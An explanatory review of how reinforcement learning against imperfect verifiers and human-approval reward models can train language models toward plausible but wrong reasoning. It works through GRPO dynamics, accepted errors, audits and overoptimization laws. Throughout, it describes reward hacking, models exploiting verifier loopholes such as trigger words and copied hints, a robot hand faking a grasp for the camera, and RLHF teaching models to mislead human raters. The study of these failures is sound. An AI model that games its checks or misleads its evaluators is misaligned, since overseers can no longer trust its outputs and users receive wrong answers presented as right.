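# Reinforcement learning that rewards answers for looking correct, and the plausible but wrong reasoning it can produce in language models

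## What does it mean to reward a model for an answer that looks correct?

A large language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Developers first train it to predict existing writing. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a check scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score, or reward, stands in for what the developers care about, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. If the check passes a wrong answer because it resembles a right one, training pushes the model towards writing more wrong answers that look right.

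### The training loop

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes a short cycle. The policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) writes responses to prompts from a training set. A scorer gives each response a number. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters a little, and the cycle starts again, often for thousands or millions of batches. The change has this form:

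Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(response | prompt)

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for the policy. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more probable, and Ψ measures how good the response was. The update makes the response more probable if Ψ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Many developers add a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original model.

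GRPO, a common algorithm for training on reasoning problems, computes Ψ by sampling several responses to the same prompt, subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training therefore makes a response more likely when it scores above the group's average. If all the responses score the same, the model learns nothing from that group.

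The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for the model that made it popular. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and the run for the first version, R1-Zero, lasted 10,400 steps. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response used the required tags, not on the reasoning in between. The model's first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. So a reward that ignores the reasoning can still improve the answers a great deal.

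### A proof with one bad step

Suppose the model must prove that all powers of ten (1, 10, 100 and so on) leave the same remainder when divided by 9, and state the remainder. The answer is 1. A sound proof is that each power of ten is one more than either 0 or a string of nines, and 9 divides all of these.

The model writes a proof by induction instead. Induction establishes a claim for every whole number n by proving it for n = 1 and then showing that if it holds for n it also holds for n + 1. The response runs as follows:

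> We claim that in any collection of n powers of ten, all members leave the same remainder. This is trivially true for n = 1. Suppose the claim holds for n, and take n + 1 powers of ten. If we set the last one aside, the other n share a remainder by assumption. If we set the first one aside instead, the other n again share a remainder. The two groups overlap, so all n + 1 share one remainder. Since 10 leaves remainder 1, the common remainder is 1.

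The error is in the claim that "the two groups overlap". When n = 1, each group holds a single number, and the groups have no member in common. The step is valid for every larger n, but the induction fails because it cannot get from one number to two. The proof also never uses any property of powers of ten, so the same argument applied to whole numbers would appear to show that 4 and 5 leave the same remainder on division by 9. George Pólya set a version of this fallacy as an exercise in 1954.

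This response has a true conclusion, but its argument is invalid because at least one step doesn't follow from what came before. It still looks like a valid argument, with its base case, its assumption for n, its step to n + 1 and its closing line all in the expected places. People easily confuse having a true conclusion, being valid and looking valid, because the three tend to occur together in human writing. But a valid proof in clumsy prose may look like nonsense, and the "whole numbers" version of the induction still looks valid even though its argument is invalid and its conclusion is false.

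The art historian Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao write in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) that experienced readers of mathematics form an impression of an argument from its "smell" well before checking the steps. This has worked reasonably well because people with poor mathematical judgement tend to leave superficial signs of it in their writing. The impression is less reliable for AI-generated mathematics, which can look flawless and still contain an elementary blunder.

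### Five kinds of verifier

A verifier is whatever assigns the reward. Five kinds are in use, and they differ in how much of a response they inspect.

A human rater reads all or part of the response, depending on time, and either scores it or picks the better of two. Errors the rater overlooks can go unpenalized, and expertise makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. Klowden and Tao observe that even mathematicians often accept a plausible argument with minimal checking and reserve their suspicion for surprising claims. The remainder proof has a familiar layout and an unsurprising conclusion, so a hurried rater would probably accept it, though one who remembers the fallacy would try n = 1 and reject it.

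Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers commonly train a second model to predict them and use its predictions as the reward. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model takes in text and returns a number, with no separate procedure for testing whether an inference holds. It can give a high score to a wrong response that shares enough features with responses that raters liked. If tidy inductions did well in its training data, it would tend to score the remainder proof highly. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called such a model "just a vibe check", in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his website. Karpathy objected that it measures what looks good to people rather than whether the problem is solved, and that a policy soon learns to exploit it.

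That remark dates from a time when RLHF was the main form of reinforcement learning for language models. In a December 2025 review of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called training on automatically checked rewards the "de facto new major stage". DeepSeek still used a learned reward model for general requests, which have no answer key, and trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses compared by another language model rather than by people. It judged helpfulness from the final summary alone, not the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs.

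In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a key. For code, it runs the submitted program against tests. The learning algorithms are the same as in RLHF, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 3*, and only the source of the reward differs. Because the comparison checks only the answer, a remainder proof that ends in 1 gets full marks whenever the key is 1, even if its reasoning is wrong.

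Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such checker produced 10.4% false negatives (right answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted). Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer does not count as a false positive under this measure.

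A grader model is a language model instructed to read the response and return a verdict. It often works from a rubric, a written marking scheme. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted combination of the verdicts, with negative weights for faults. One demanding prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the model to be "a strict grader who pretends not to know much math" and to work through the whole proof, quoting a few sentences at a time and examining each passage for unjustified claims.

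A grader that did this would reach "the two groups overlap" and check whether they do, but a given model may not do it. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model verifier produced 33.6% false positives on MATH-500, and some judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. A loose rubric makes it even easier for the remainder proof to pass, because the proof has a base case, states the assumption, moves from n to n + 1, and reaches the right final answer.

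The strictest of the five is a formal proof checker such as Lean, a language for mathematics in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. Writing the remainder proof in Lean would require producing a number that lies in both groups. For n = 1 there is no such number, so Lean would reject the proof. A formal checker can still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the checker certifies only the formal statement, which may differ from the claim someone meant to prove.

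### Accepted errors and how to count them

In a hypothetical example, the policy writes 16 responses to the remainder prompt. Three give the sound proof, five give the faulty induction, and the other eight reach a wrong answer or report finding none. Under answer comparison, the first eight receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO assigns an advantage of +1 to every accepted response and −1 to every other. It therefore reinforces the faulty induction as strongly as the sound proof. If the policy had to write its proofs in Lean, only the three sound ones would receive a reward. GRPO would then assign them an advantage of about +2.08 and every other response, including the faulty inductions, about −0.48.

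*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines accepted errors as responses that satisfy the verifier but fail the intended task. The five faulty inductions are accepted errors. RLVR maximises the total probability of acceptance, regardless of how that total divides between correct responses and accepted errors.

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Computing it requires deciding what counts as wrong, which Gupta and Joshi stress is a choice. If the task is to name the remainder, eight responses in the group are wrong and the comparison accepts none of them, so the rate is zero. If the task is to prove the result, thirteen of the same responses are wrong and the comparison accepts five, so the rate is 38%. Published rates for mathematics are usually based on the final answer, so a low rate is weak evidence that the reasoning is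 correct. The rate also differs from the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which in this group is five out of eight when the task is a proof.

Comparing answers gives an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A process reward depends on the reasoning steps, so in principle it could penalize only the sentence about overlapping groups. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a tradeoff between the two. Outcome rewards are reliable when the verifier is, but they don't directly show which steps helped. Process rewards do, but they usually come from a learned model, which can be biased and which a policy can exploit.

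When a program can check the reasons for an answer exactly, researchers can measure how little information an outcome reward carries about those reasons. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports such a test, using decisions made under written policies that the researchers had turned into executable code. When an outcome-only verifier had to rank a faithful explanation of a decision against an unfaithful one, it chose wrongly 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

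Reward hacking is a property of a training run, not of a single response. The measured reward rises while performance on the intended task falls or stays flat. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Moya and colleagues use a related formal definition from Skalse and co-workers (2022): a stand-in reward is hackable if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher than the other on the stand-in but lower on the true objective. A verifier can accept errors for a whole run without any reward hacking if correct responses increase fast enough.

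### Selection without intent

A model can learn to produce answers that look correct without intending to deceive anyone, although the word "hacking" suggests intent. The update uses a response, its probability and its reward, so it would work the same way on a model with no representation of a reader, a marker or a lie. In the group of 16, a response that broke off and admitted that the inductive step didn't work earned −1, while the faulty induction that skipped the gap earned +1. Over many prompts, that difference alone can shift a policy from admitting gaps to glossing over them. A model might also come to represent its verifier and write for it, but that claim needs separate evidence.

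Training can reinforce an error only if the policy already produces it occasionally and the verifier accepts it for a reason the policy can reproduce. Gupta and Joshi find that random verifier errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it. Even then, the outcome can vary, because sound proofs are rewarded too, and which kind of response gains more probability depends on details of the policy and the update.

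There are also reasons to doubt that the reward matters much. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training is "robust to erroneous rewards". Klowden and Tao explain why AI mathematics looks flawless without mentioning rewards. They say developers design these models to produce text that looks as much as possible like correct human proofs. A model that has only learned to predict text might write the faulty induction because it has seen thousands of inductions laid out that way. The claim to test is therefore that rewarding answers a verifier accepts for looking correct causes language models to produce plausible but wrong reasoning more often than they would without that reward.

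## How can training raise the reward while making answers less correct?

When a verifier gives full marks to both the sound remainder proof and the faulty induction, training makes accepted responses more common, but the reward doesn't determine how much of the increase goes to each. In Moya and colleagues' analysis, that depends on how common each kind of response already is and on which kinds the policy represents in similar ways.

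### Correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses

Responses fall into three groups. G contains the correct responses, H (for "hack") the accepted errors, and N the responses that the verifier rejects. The policy produces responses from these groups with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. The acceptance probability is p = p_G + p_H, and the error share, q = p_H/p, is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. In the hypothetical set of 16 attempts at the remainder proof, p is 1/2 and q is 5/8.

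The analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If an accepted response earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected reward is p, the probability of acceptance. A policy that is right half the time and otherwise rejected therefore has the same expected reward as one that is always wrong but accepted half the time.

The formal definition of a hackable reward comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. With J₁ for a policy's expected total under the stand-in reward and J₂ for its expected total under the true one, the set of policies under consideration must contain some π and π′ such that

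J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A stand-in reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. A stand-in that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, at least if the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone. But if the set of possible policies includes all those that choose actions at random, with any probabilities, the stand-in can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

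A verifier that accepts even one wrong response is hackable in principle. If a policy answers correctly half the time and gives rejected answers the other half, switching to always giving the accepted wrong response raises the reward from 0.5 to 1 and lowers correctness from 0.5 to 0. But Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A particular run leads to hacking only if training moves the policy along such a path.

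### When correctness falls

Correctness is p_G = p(1 − q), so its rate of change over training time t is

dp_G/dt = (1 − q)·dp/dt − p·dq/dt.

The first product is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. The other is the correctness lost because a larger part of what it accepts is wrong. Moya and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealised form of training that takes infinitely small steps in exactly the direction that raises p fastest. Acceptance can't fall under gradient flow. They prove that a run contains an earlier and a later policy with higher reward and lower correctness if and only if, at some moment,

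p·dq/dt > (1 − q)·dp/dt.

Correctness can therefore improve even as a larger share of accepted answers is wrong. If acceptance goes from 40% to 80% while that error share goes from 25% to 50%, correctness rises from 30% to 40%. Accepted errors also rise, from 10% to 40% of all answers.

### A policy with three possible responses

The smallest example has one prompt and three possible responses, one from each group. The policy stores a number θ, called a logit, for each response, and the probability of a response is e^θ divided by the sum of e^θ over all three (the softmax function). Exact gradient ascent on p changes the logits at these rates:

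- correct: p_G(1 − p)
- accepted error: p_H(1 − p)
- rejected: −p(1 − p)

An accepted response earns 1 when the average reward is p, so its advantage is 1 − p. The push on its logit is that advantage multiplied by the probability of producing the response. The correct response and the accepted error have the same advantage, but the more common of the two gets the larger push. It follows that

d/dt log(p_H/p_G) = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

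dp_G/dt = p_G(1 − p)[p_G − p_G² − p_H² + p(1 − p)].

The correct response starts with probability 0.10, the accepted error with 0.20 and the rejected error with 0.70. The square bracket then equals 0.26, so the probability of a correct response rises at first. Integrating the equations gives the figures below. The last column shows the results when the first two starting probabilities are swapped.

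| Acceptance p | Correct, from 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.70 | Accepted error, same run | Error share q | Correct, from 0.20 / 0.10 / 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (start) | 0.100 | 0.200 | 67% | 0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.145 | 0.355 | 71% | 0.355 |
| 0.75 | 0.171 | 0.579 | 77% | 0.579 |
| 0.90 | 0.149 | 0.751 | 83% | 0.751 |
| 0.99 | 0.065 | 0.925 | 93% | 0.925 |

Early in the run, both accepted responses gain probability from the rejected one. Rising acceptance adds to correctness at a rate of about 0.023, while the shift towards errors subtracts only 0.005. By the time acceptance reaches 0.90, the rejected response has only 0.10 probability left, and the error is also gaining probability from the correct answer. Rising acceptance then adds about 0.002 and the shift subtracts about 0.007, so correctness falls. Near p = 1 the square bracket is roughly p_H(p_G − p_H), which is negative whenever the error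 is more common than the correct answer.

Correctness can fall all the way toward zero. Training leaves the quantity e^(−θ_G) − e^(−θ_H) unchanged, where θ_G and θ_H are the logits of the correct response and the error. If each logit starts as the logarithm of its probability, the quantity is 10 − 5 = 5. The correct response's weight e^(θ_G) therefore never exceeds 0.2, while the error's weight grows without limit, so correctness tends to zero. If the starting probabilities are exchanged, it tends to one. This sensitivity to a small difference in the starting policy is a property of this very simple policy, not of language models in general.

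The objective itself doesn't require this outcome either. Any policy with p = 1 maximises the reward, whatever its mixture of right and wrong answers. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) compare gradient training with the exact optimum of a common variant, in which the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original policy. That optimum multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. Correct responses and accepted errors get the same multiplier, so their ratio doesn't change. If the original probabilities were 0.10 for correct responses, 0.20 for accepted errors and 0.70 for rejected responses, a very weak penalty would give an optimum of about one third correct and two thirds wrong, more than tripling the probability of a correct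 response. The collapse in the table comes from the path gradient ascent takes without this penalty.

### Hack bias and leakage

A language model doesn't keep a separate logit for every response. The same parameters produce all of them, so an update that makes one response more likely also affects others. To handle this, Moya and colleagues give each group S a vector s_S, the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. It points in the direction that raises that logarithm fastest. Their general formula is

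d/dt log(p_H/p_G) = p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The error share grows exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive. The term q‖s_H − s_G‖², called the *hack bias*, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the update favours them more as they become more common.

The *correctness-to-hack leakage* is the dot product (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N). It is positive if the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. In the three-response example, the leakage is always −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so errors gain share whenever they make up more than half of accepted responses.

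Shared features can move that threshold a long way, as a small simulation in the same paper shows. Each response in it has four numerical features, and the policy learns a weight for each feature. All accepted responses score about 1 on one feature, which separates them from rejected ones. On another feature, accepted errors average +1 and correct responses −1. The researchers varied where the rejected responses fell on that second feature. With 30% of accepted responses wrong at the start, they found:

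- When the rejected responses averaged +0.5, on the errors' side, acceptance and correctness rose together.
- When they averaged −0.5, correctness rose and later fell.
- When they averaged −1.5, correctness began to fall after only a brief rise.

In the last two cases, rejected responses resemble correct ones on that feature, so moving the model away from the rejected responses also moves it away from the correct ones. At the start of training, the error share grows if it is above 75% in the first case, above 25% in the second, and above zero in the third.

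Suppose a policy writes mathematical proofs, and its honest failures and sound proofs both contain caveats such as "this step needs checking", while the wrong proofs that the grader accepts contain none. Penalising the failures could then teach the policy to drop the caveats, which would also make the sound proofs less likely. The accepted wrong proofs could therefore grow from a minority of responses to a majority, which can't happen in the three-response example.

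### The same error on many prompts

A model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can make an error on another more or less likely. Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications with two-digit answers. The model was small enough for them to compute the probability of every possible answer exactly. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer for each problem. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

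With GRPO, the error share fell by about 10 percentage points when the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, but rose by about 66 points when it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64. An answer rewarded on only one problem scores below average on the other 63, so training makes it less likely there. Because the problems share parameters, this also makes the answer less likely on the problem that rewards it. There is no such penalty when every problem rewards the answer. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on whether problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

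The number of errors a verifier makes is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do. In another test, Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that each stopped it from accepting the same number of wrong answers. Removing the error that it accepted on every problem left the model up to 38 points more accurate than removing scattered errors, although the gap was only 8 points at a smaller learning rate.

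This matters for proofs because a model can write an induction that glosses over its difficult step for thousands of problems, while a particular wrong number is usually acceptable for one at most. If the result carries over to proofs, training would tend to suppress the wrong number and amplify the bluff. This is an extrapolation, because the shared errors in the experiment were identical two-digit strings that the researchers had planted during earlier training, rather than shared habits of reasoning.

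### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

Much of the reassuring theory about imperfect verifiers concerns a different kind of mistake. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, assume that the verifier errs at random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on whether the response is right. Let TPR be the chance that it accepts a correct response and FPR its false-positive rate. In their model of GRPO, the probability b of a wrong response changes at the rate

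db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)², with J = TPR − FPR,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. If J is positive, b goes to zero. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones would slow training down but not change where it ends. The researchers added random errors to the rewards of a three-billion-parameter model learning to write Python and saw the predicted switch from improvement to decline at J = 0.

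Training can tolerate random verifier mistakes because a correct response still earns more on average than any wrong one. But an accepted error of the kind in the table earns full reward every time, the same as a correct response. A positive J doesn't rule this out. At the start of the run from 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, the verifier accepts every correct response and 22% of wrong ones, so J is 0.78. When acceptance reaches 0.99, the verifier accepts about 99% of the wrong responses the policy produces. The verifier hasn't changed, but the policy has moved to the wrong responses that pass. J stays positive throughout the run, even while correctness falls.

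Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of mistake in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, training models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add decimal numbers. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final result, while repeatable false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, and the models stopped improving.

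Egashira and colleagues also built verifiers that accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct working, and their accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When it was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, because the models learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output block containing an arbitrary number. The reward required only the word, but the models learned a style of response along with it, and that style replaced the arithmetic that would have given the right answer. The false-positive rate at the start of training didn't predict whether accuracy would level off or collapse, and they found that total collapse was possible even when that rate was very low.

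### Why the training record cannot expose accepted errors

A developer who watches the training run closely can still miss the problem, as the table above shows. Swapping the labels "correct" and "accepted error" in the run that starts from 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 gives the run that starts from 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. The two runs have the same prompts, samples, rewards, gradients and acceptance curve, but correctness ends near 7% in one and 93% in the other.

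Moya and colleagues prove this observation formally. Their training record includes every prompt, response and reward, along with the policy's parameters, its probabilities and anything computable from them, but no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. They compare a world in which every accepted response is right with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so the record has the same distribution. Any alarm based on the record is therefore equally likely to go off whether or not the verifier has accepted wrong responses.

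Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help to find them. Even with that knowledge, the record is consistent with any particular accepted response being right or wrong. A method that uses only the record makes the same prediction in both cases, so in at least one of them it is wrong with probability 1/2 or more.

The last negative result is about whether a developer can change the updates so that p_H falls and p_G doesn't. If the labels might be swapped, the same change might make correct responses rarer, so no rule based only on the record can guarantee success in both cases.

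A penalty for moving away from the original policy has the same limitation. It restricts how far the probability of errors can move but not the direction, so it can hold back helpful changes as easily as harmful ones. In the multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues found that a strong penalty kept training from suppressing errors that the verifier accepted on only one problem, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

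These proofs rule out guarantees only for methods that know nothing about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts. Other information can still expose errors that the verifier accepts. For example, a mathematician who reads the faulty induction and tries n = 1 can rule out the case in which the proof is sound. A better verifier, a known constraint on the answer, or a test that the training reward doesn't include can also provide such information.

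### What audits change

An audit determines whether an accepted response is actually correct. A developer can use the errors found in audits to estimate ∇p_H, the direction in parameter space that makes accepted errors more common, and then update the parameters in the opposite direction. But correct responses depend on the same parameters, so this update can make them rarer too.

Moya and colleagues deal with this by first removing the part of ∇p_H that lies along the reward gradient g. If P is the operation that removes it, training follows

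dθ/dt = g − λP∇p_H,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction has no immediate effect on the growth of acceptance. Since acceptance is the sum of p_G and p_H, whatever it takes from errors at that moment goes to correct responses. The probability of errors falls outright when

λ‖P∇p_H‖² > g·∇p_H,

that is, when the correction is stronger than the push that errors get from the reward.

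At the start of the three-response run, the correction changes the logits of the correct response, the accepted wrong response and the rejected response in the proportions +0.071, −0.057 and −0.014. It mostly moves probability from the accepted wrong response to the correct one and has little effect on the rejected response. The error share starts to fall once λ exceeds about 0.54, but the error's probability falls only once λ exceeds about 5.9, because the total probability of accepted responses is still growing quickly.

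The theorem assumes that audits cover all the errors the policy produces. In practice, a developer can audit a random sample and give each audited error more weight. If the developer audits a quarter of accepted responses, each error found counts four times. The estimate is then right on average but noisier, so a single update may move the policy in the wrong direction. The guarantee does not cover errors that have no chance of being audited, and wrong audit labels would weaken the correction.

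### Tests on language models

To test whether these results hold outside the equations, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on a digit-replacement task. Each prompt gives six digits, all of them 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair of digits. The correct answer has twelve digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint that ends in the correct pair but has an error before it, so a model that copies the hint passes.

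Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 sampled responses in all, and tested the resulting model on unseen combinations of rules and inputs. The figures are averages over five runs, except those for the starting model.

| | Correct | Accepted error | Accepted in total |
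|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| GRPO with all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| GRPO with a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |

The three trained models look equally good if one sees only the last column. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses averaged 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Removing the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient helped mainly with speed. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with this step and 65.6% without it, but the simpler correction ended slightly higher, at 98.4% on the test.

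The experiment confirms that GRPO can drive correctness almost to zero while the reward approaches its maximum, even with sampled responses and ordinary step sizes. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built the task around the flaw and taught the model to exploit it beforehand. Accepted errors also outnumbered correct responses at the start, in this run and in a second one with a different mixture. Copying a hint is easier than making bad reasoning convincing, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about plausible but wrong arguments.

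The theory assumes a fixed verifier, whereas a developer who notices a loophole can close it. It also assumes that the verifier never rejects correct answers, but rule-based mathematics checkers mainly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats. Training with such a checker could also reduce correctness by making the policy less likely to produce correct answers that receive no reward. The audits in the experiment were free and always right, which is easy to arrange for digit replacement but much harder for a long proof.

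*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also reports a training experiment on a task closer to reasoning than digit replacement. A four-billion-parameter model had to explain why one of the executable policies allowed or blocked a request. One imperfect verifier rewarded an explanation if the features of the request it cited were enough to determine the decision. The verifier didn't penalize irrelevant features, so the model could safely score well by citing nearly all of them. After 150 training steps, the verifier's score on held-out cases was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average, so the model could learn the task.

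In all ten further runs with changes to the model and training set-up, the flawed verifier produced a lower true score than the exact reward, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. Not every imperfect verifier had this effect; a language-model judge, for example, did no harm in the main experiment. One explanation from late in training with the flawed verifier cited eight features when only three determined the decision, and a reader who didn't know which three might well have found it more thorough.

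## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

When people supply the reward, they also reward wrong answers that convince them. Researchers saw this problem with a simulated robot before RLHF became common for language models.

### The robot hand

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and Atari players from human judgements alone. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, on average within three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score r. It assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

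e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

The agent then trained to raise its predicted score. Reward models for language commonly use the same formula, with two responses instead of two clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand in front of the object instead, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's position. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

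Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. But the errors caused by the robot's trick aren't random, because anyone watching from that camera is likely to make the same mistake.

In Pong, a different failure occurred when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what the raters wanted. Collecting new comparisons during training helps, because raters can reject the endless rallies once they see them. It wouldn't have helped with the hand, because the raters would have approved of it again.

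### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised against an imperfect reward model before its answers get worse. Human ratings were too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

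They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that the trained policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is now than under the original policy, then average over responses. With d as the square root of this divergence, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning is

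R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy. The constant α sets the gain per unit of distance d early on, and β sets how fast the gains shrink and then become losses. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. At about 2.7 times that distance, the policy is no better than the original. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it gives an infinite slope.

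The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the curve is R(d) = d(α − βd). They chose this form using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A larger policy started out better but peaked at nearly the same distance. Penalizing the KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

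Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the model's score is the true quality X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, raising the score raises the expected quality by a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the increase. When the two variances are equal, for example, expected quality rises half as much as the score. More optimisation would therefore still help. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to policies moving away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in that text, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops improving answers.

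Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline. Gao and colleagues also found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for the effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from that gap.

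Unlike the gold model, human labelers get tired and can be misled by a camera angle, so their labels are less dependable. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out cases where people choose something that only appears to be what they want, and they give the robot hand as an example. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels in reward-model training data halved the reward signal but hardly changed the models' accuracy at picking the preferred response, a standard test.

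### Testing human raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; presented at ICLR 2025) tested whether language models learn to fool people in addition to reward models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues hypothesised that a reward based on human judgements has the same flaws as those judgements, so a language model that exploits the reward will also mislead people.

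One task was reading comprehension on the QuALITY dataset. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The model was Llama-2-7B, which the researchers first trained to imitate human-written arguments. They then ran reinforcement learning with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies.

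The other task was solving programming problems from the APPS benchmark. There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues imitated the raters with a program. In a pilot study, people had checked each solution with 2.4 simple tests on average. The reward was therefore 1 if a solution passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. Real correctness, which meant passing all the tests (34 per problem on average), had a correlation of only 0.49.

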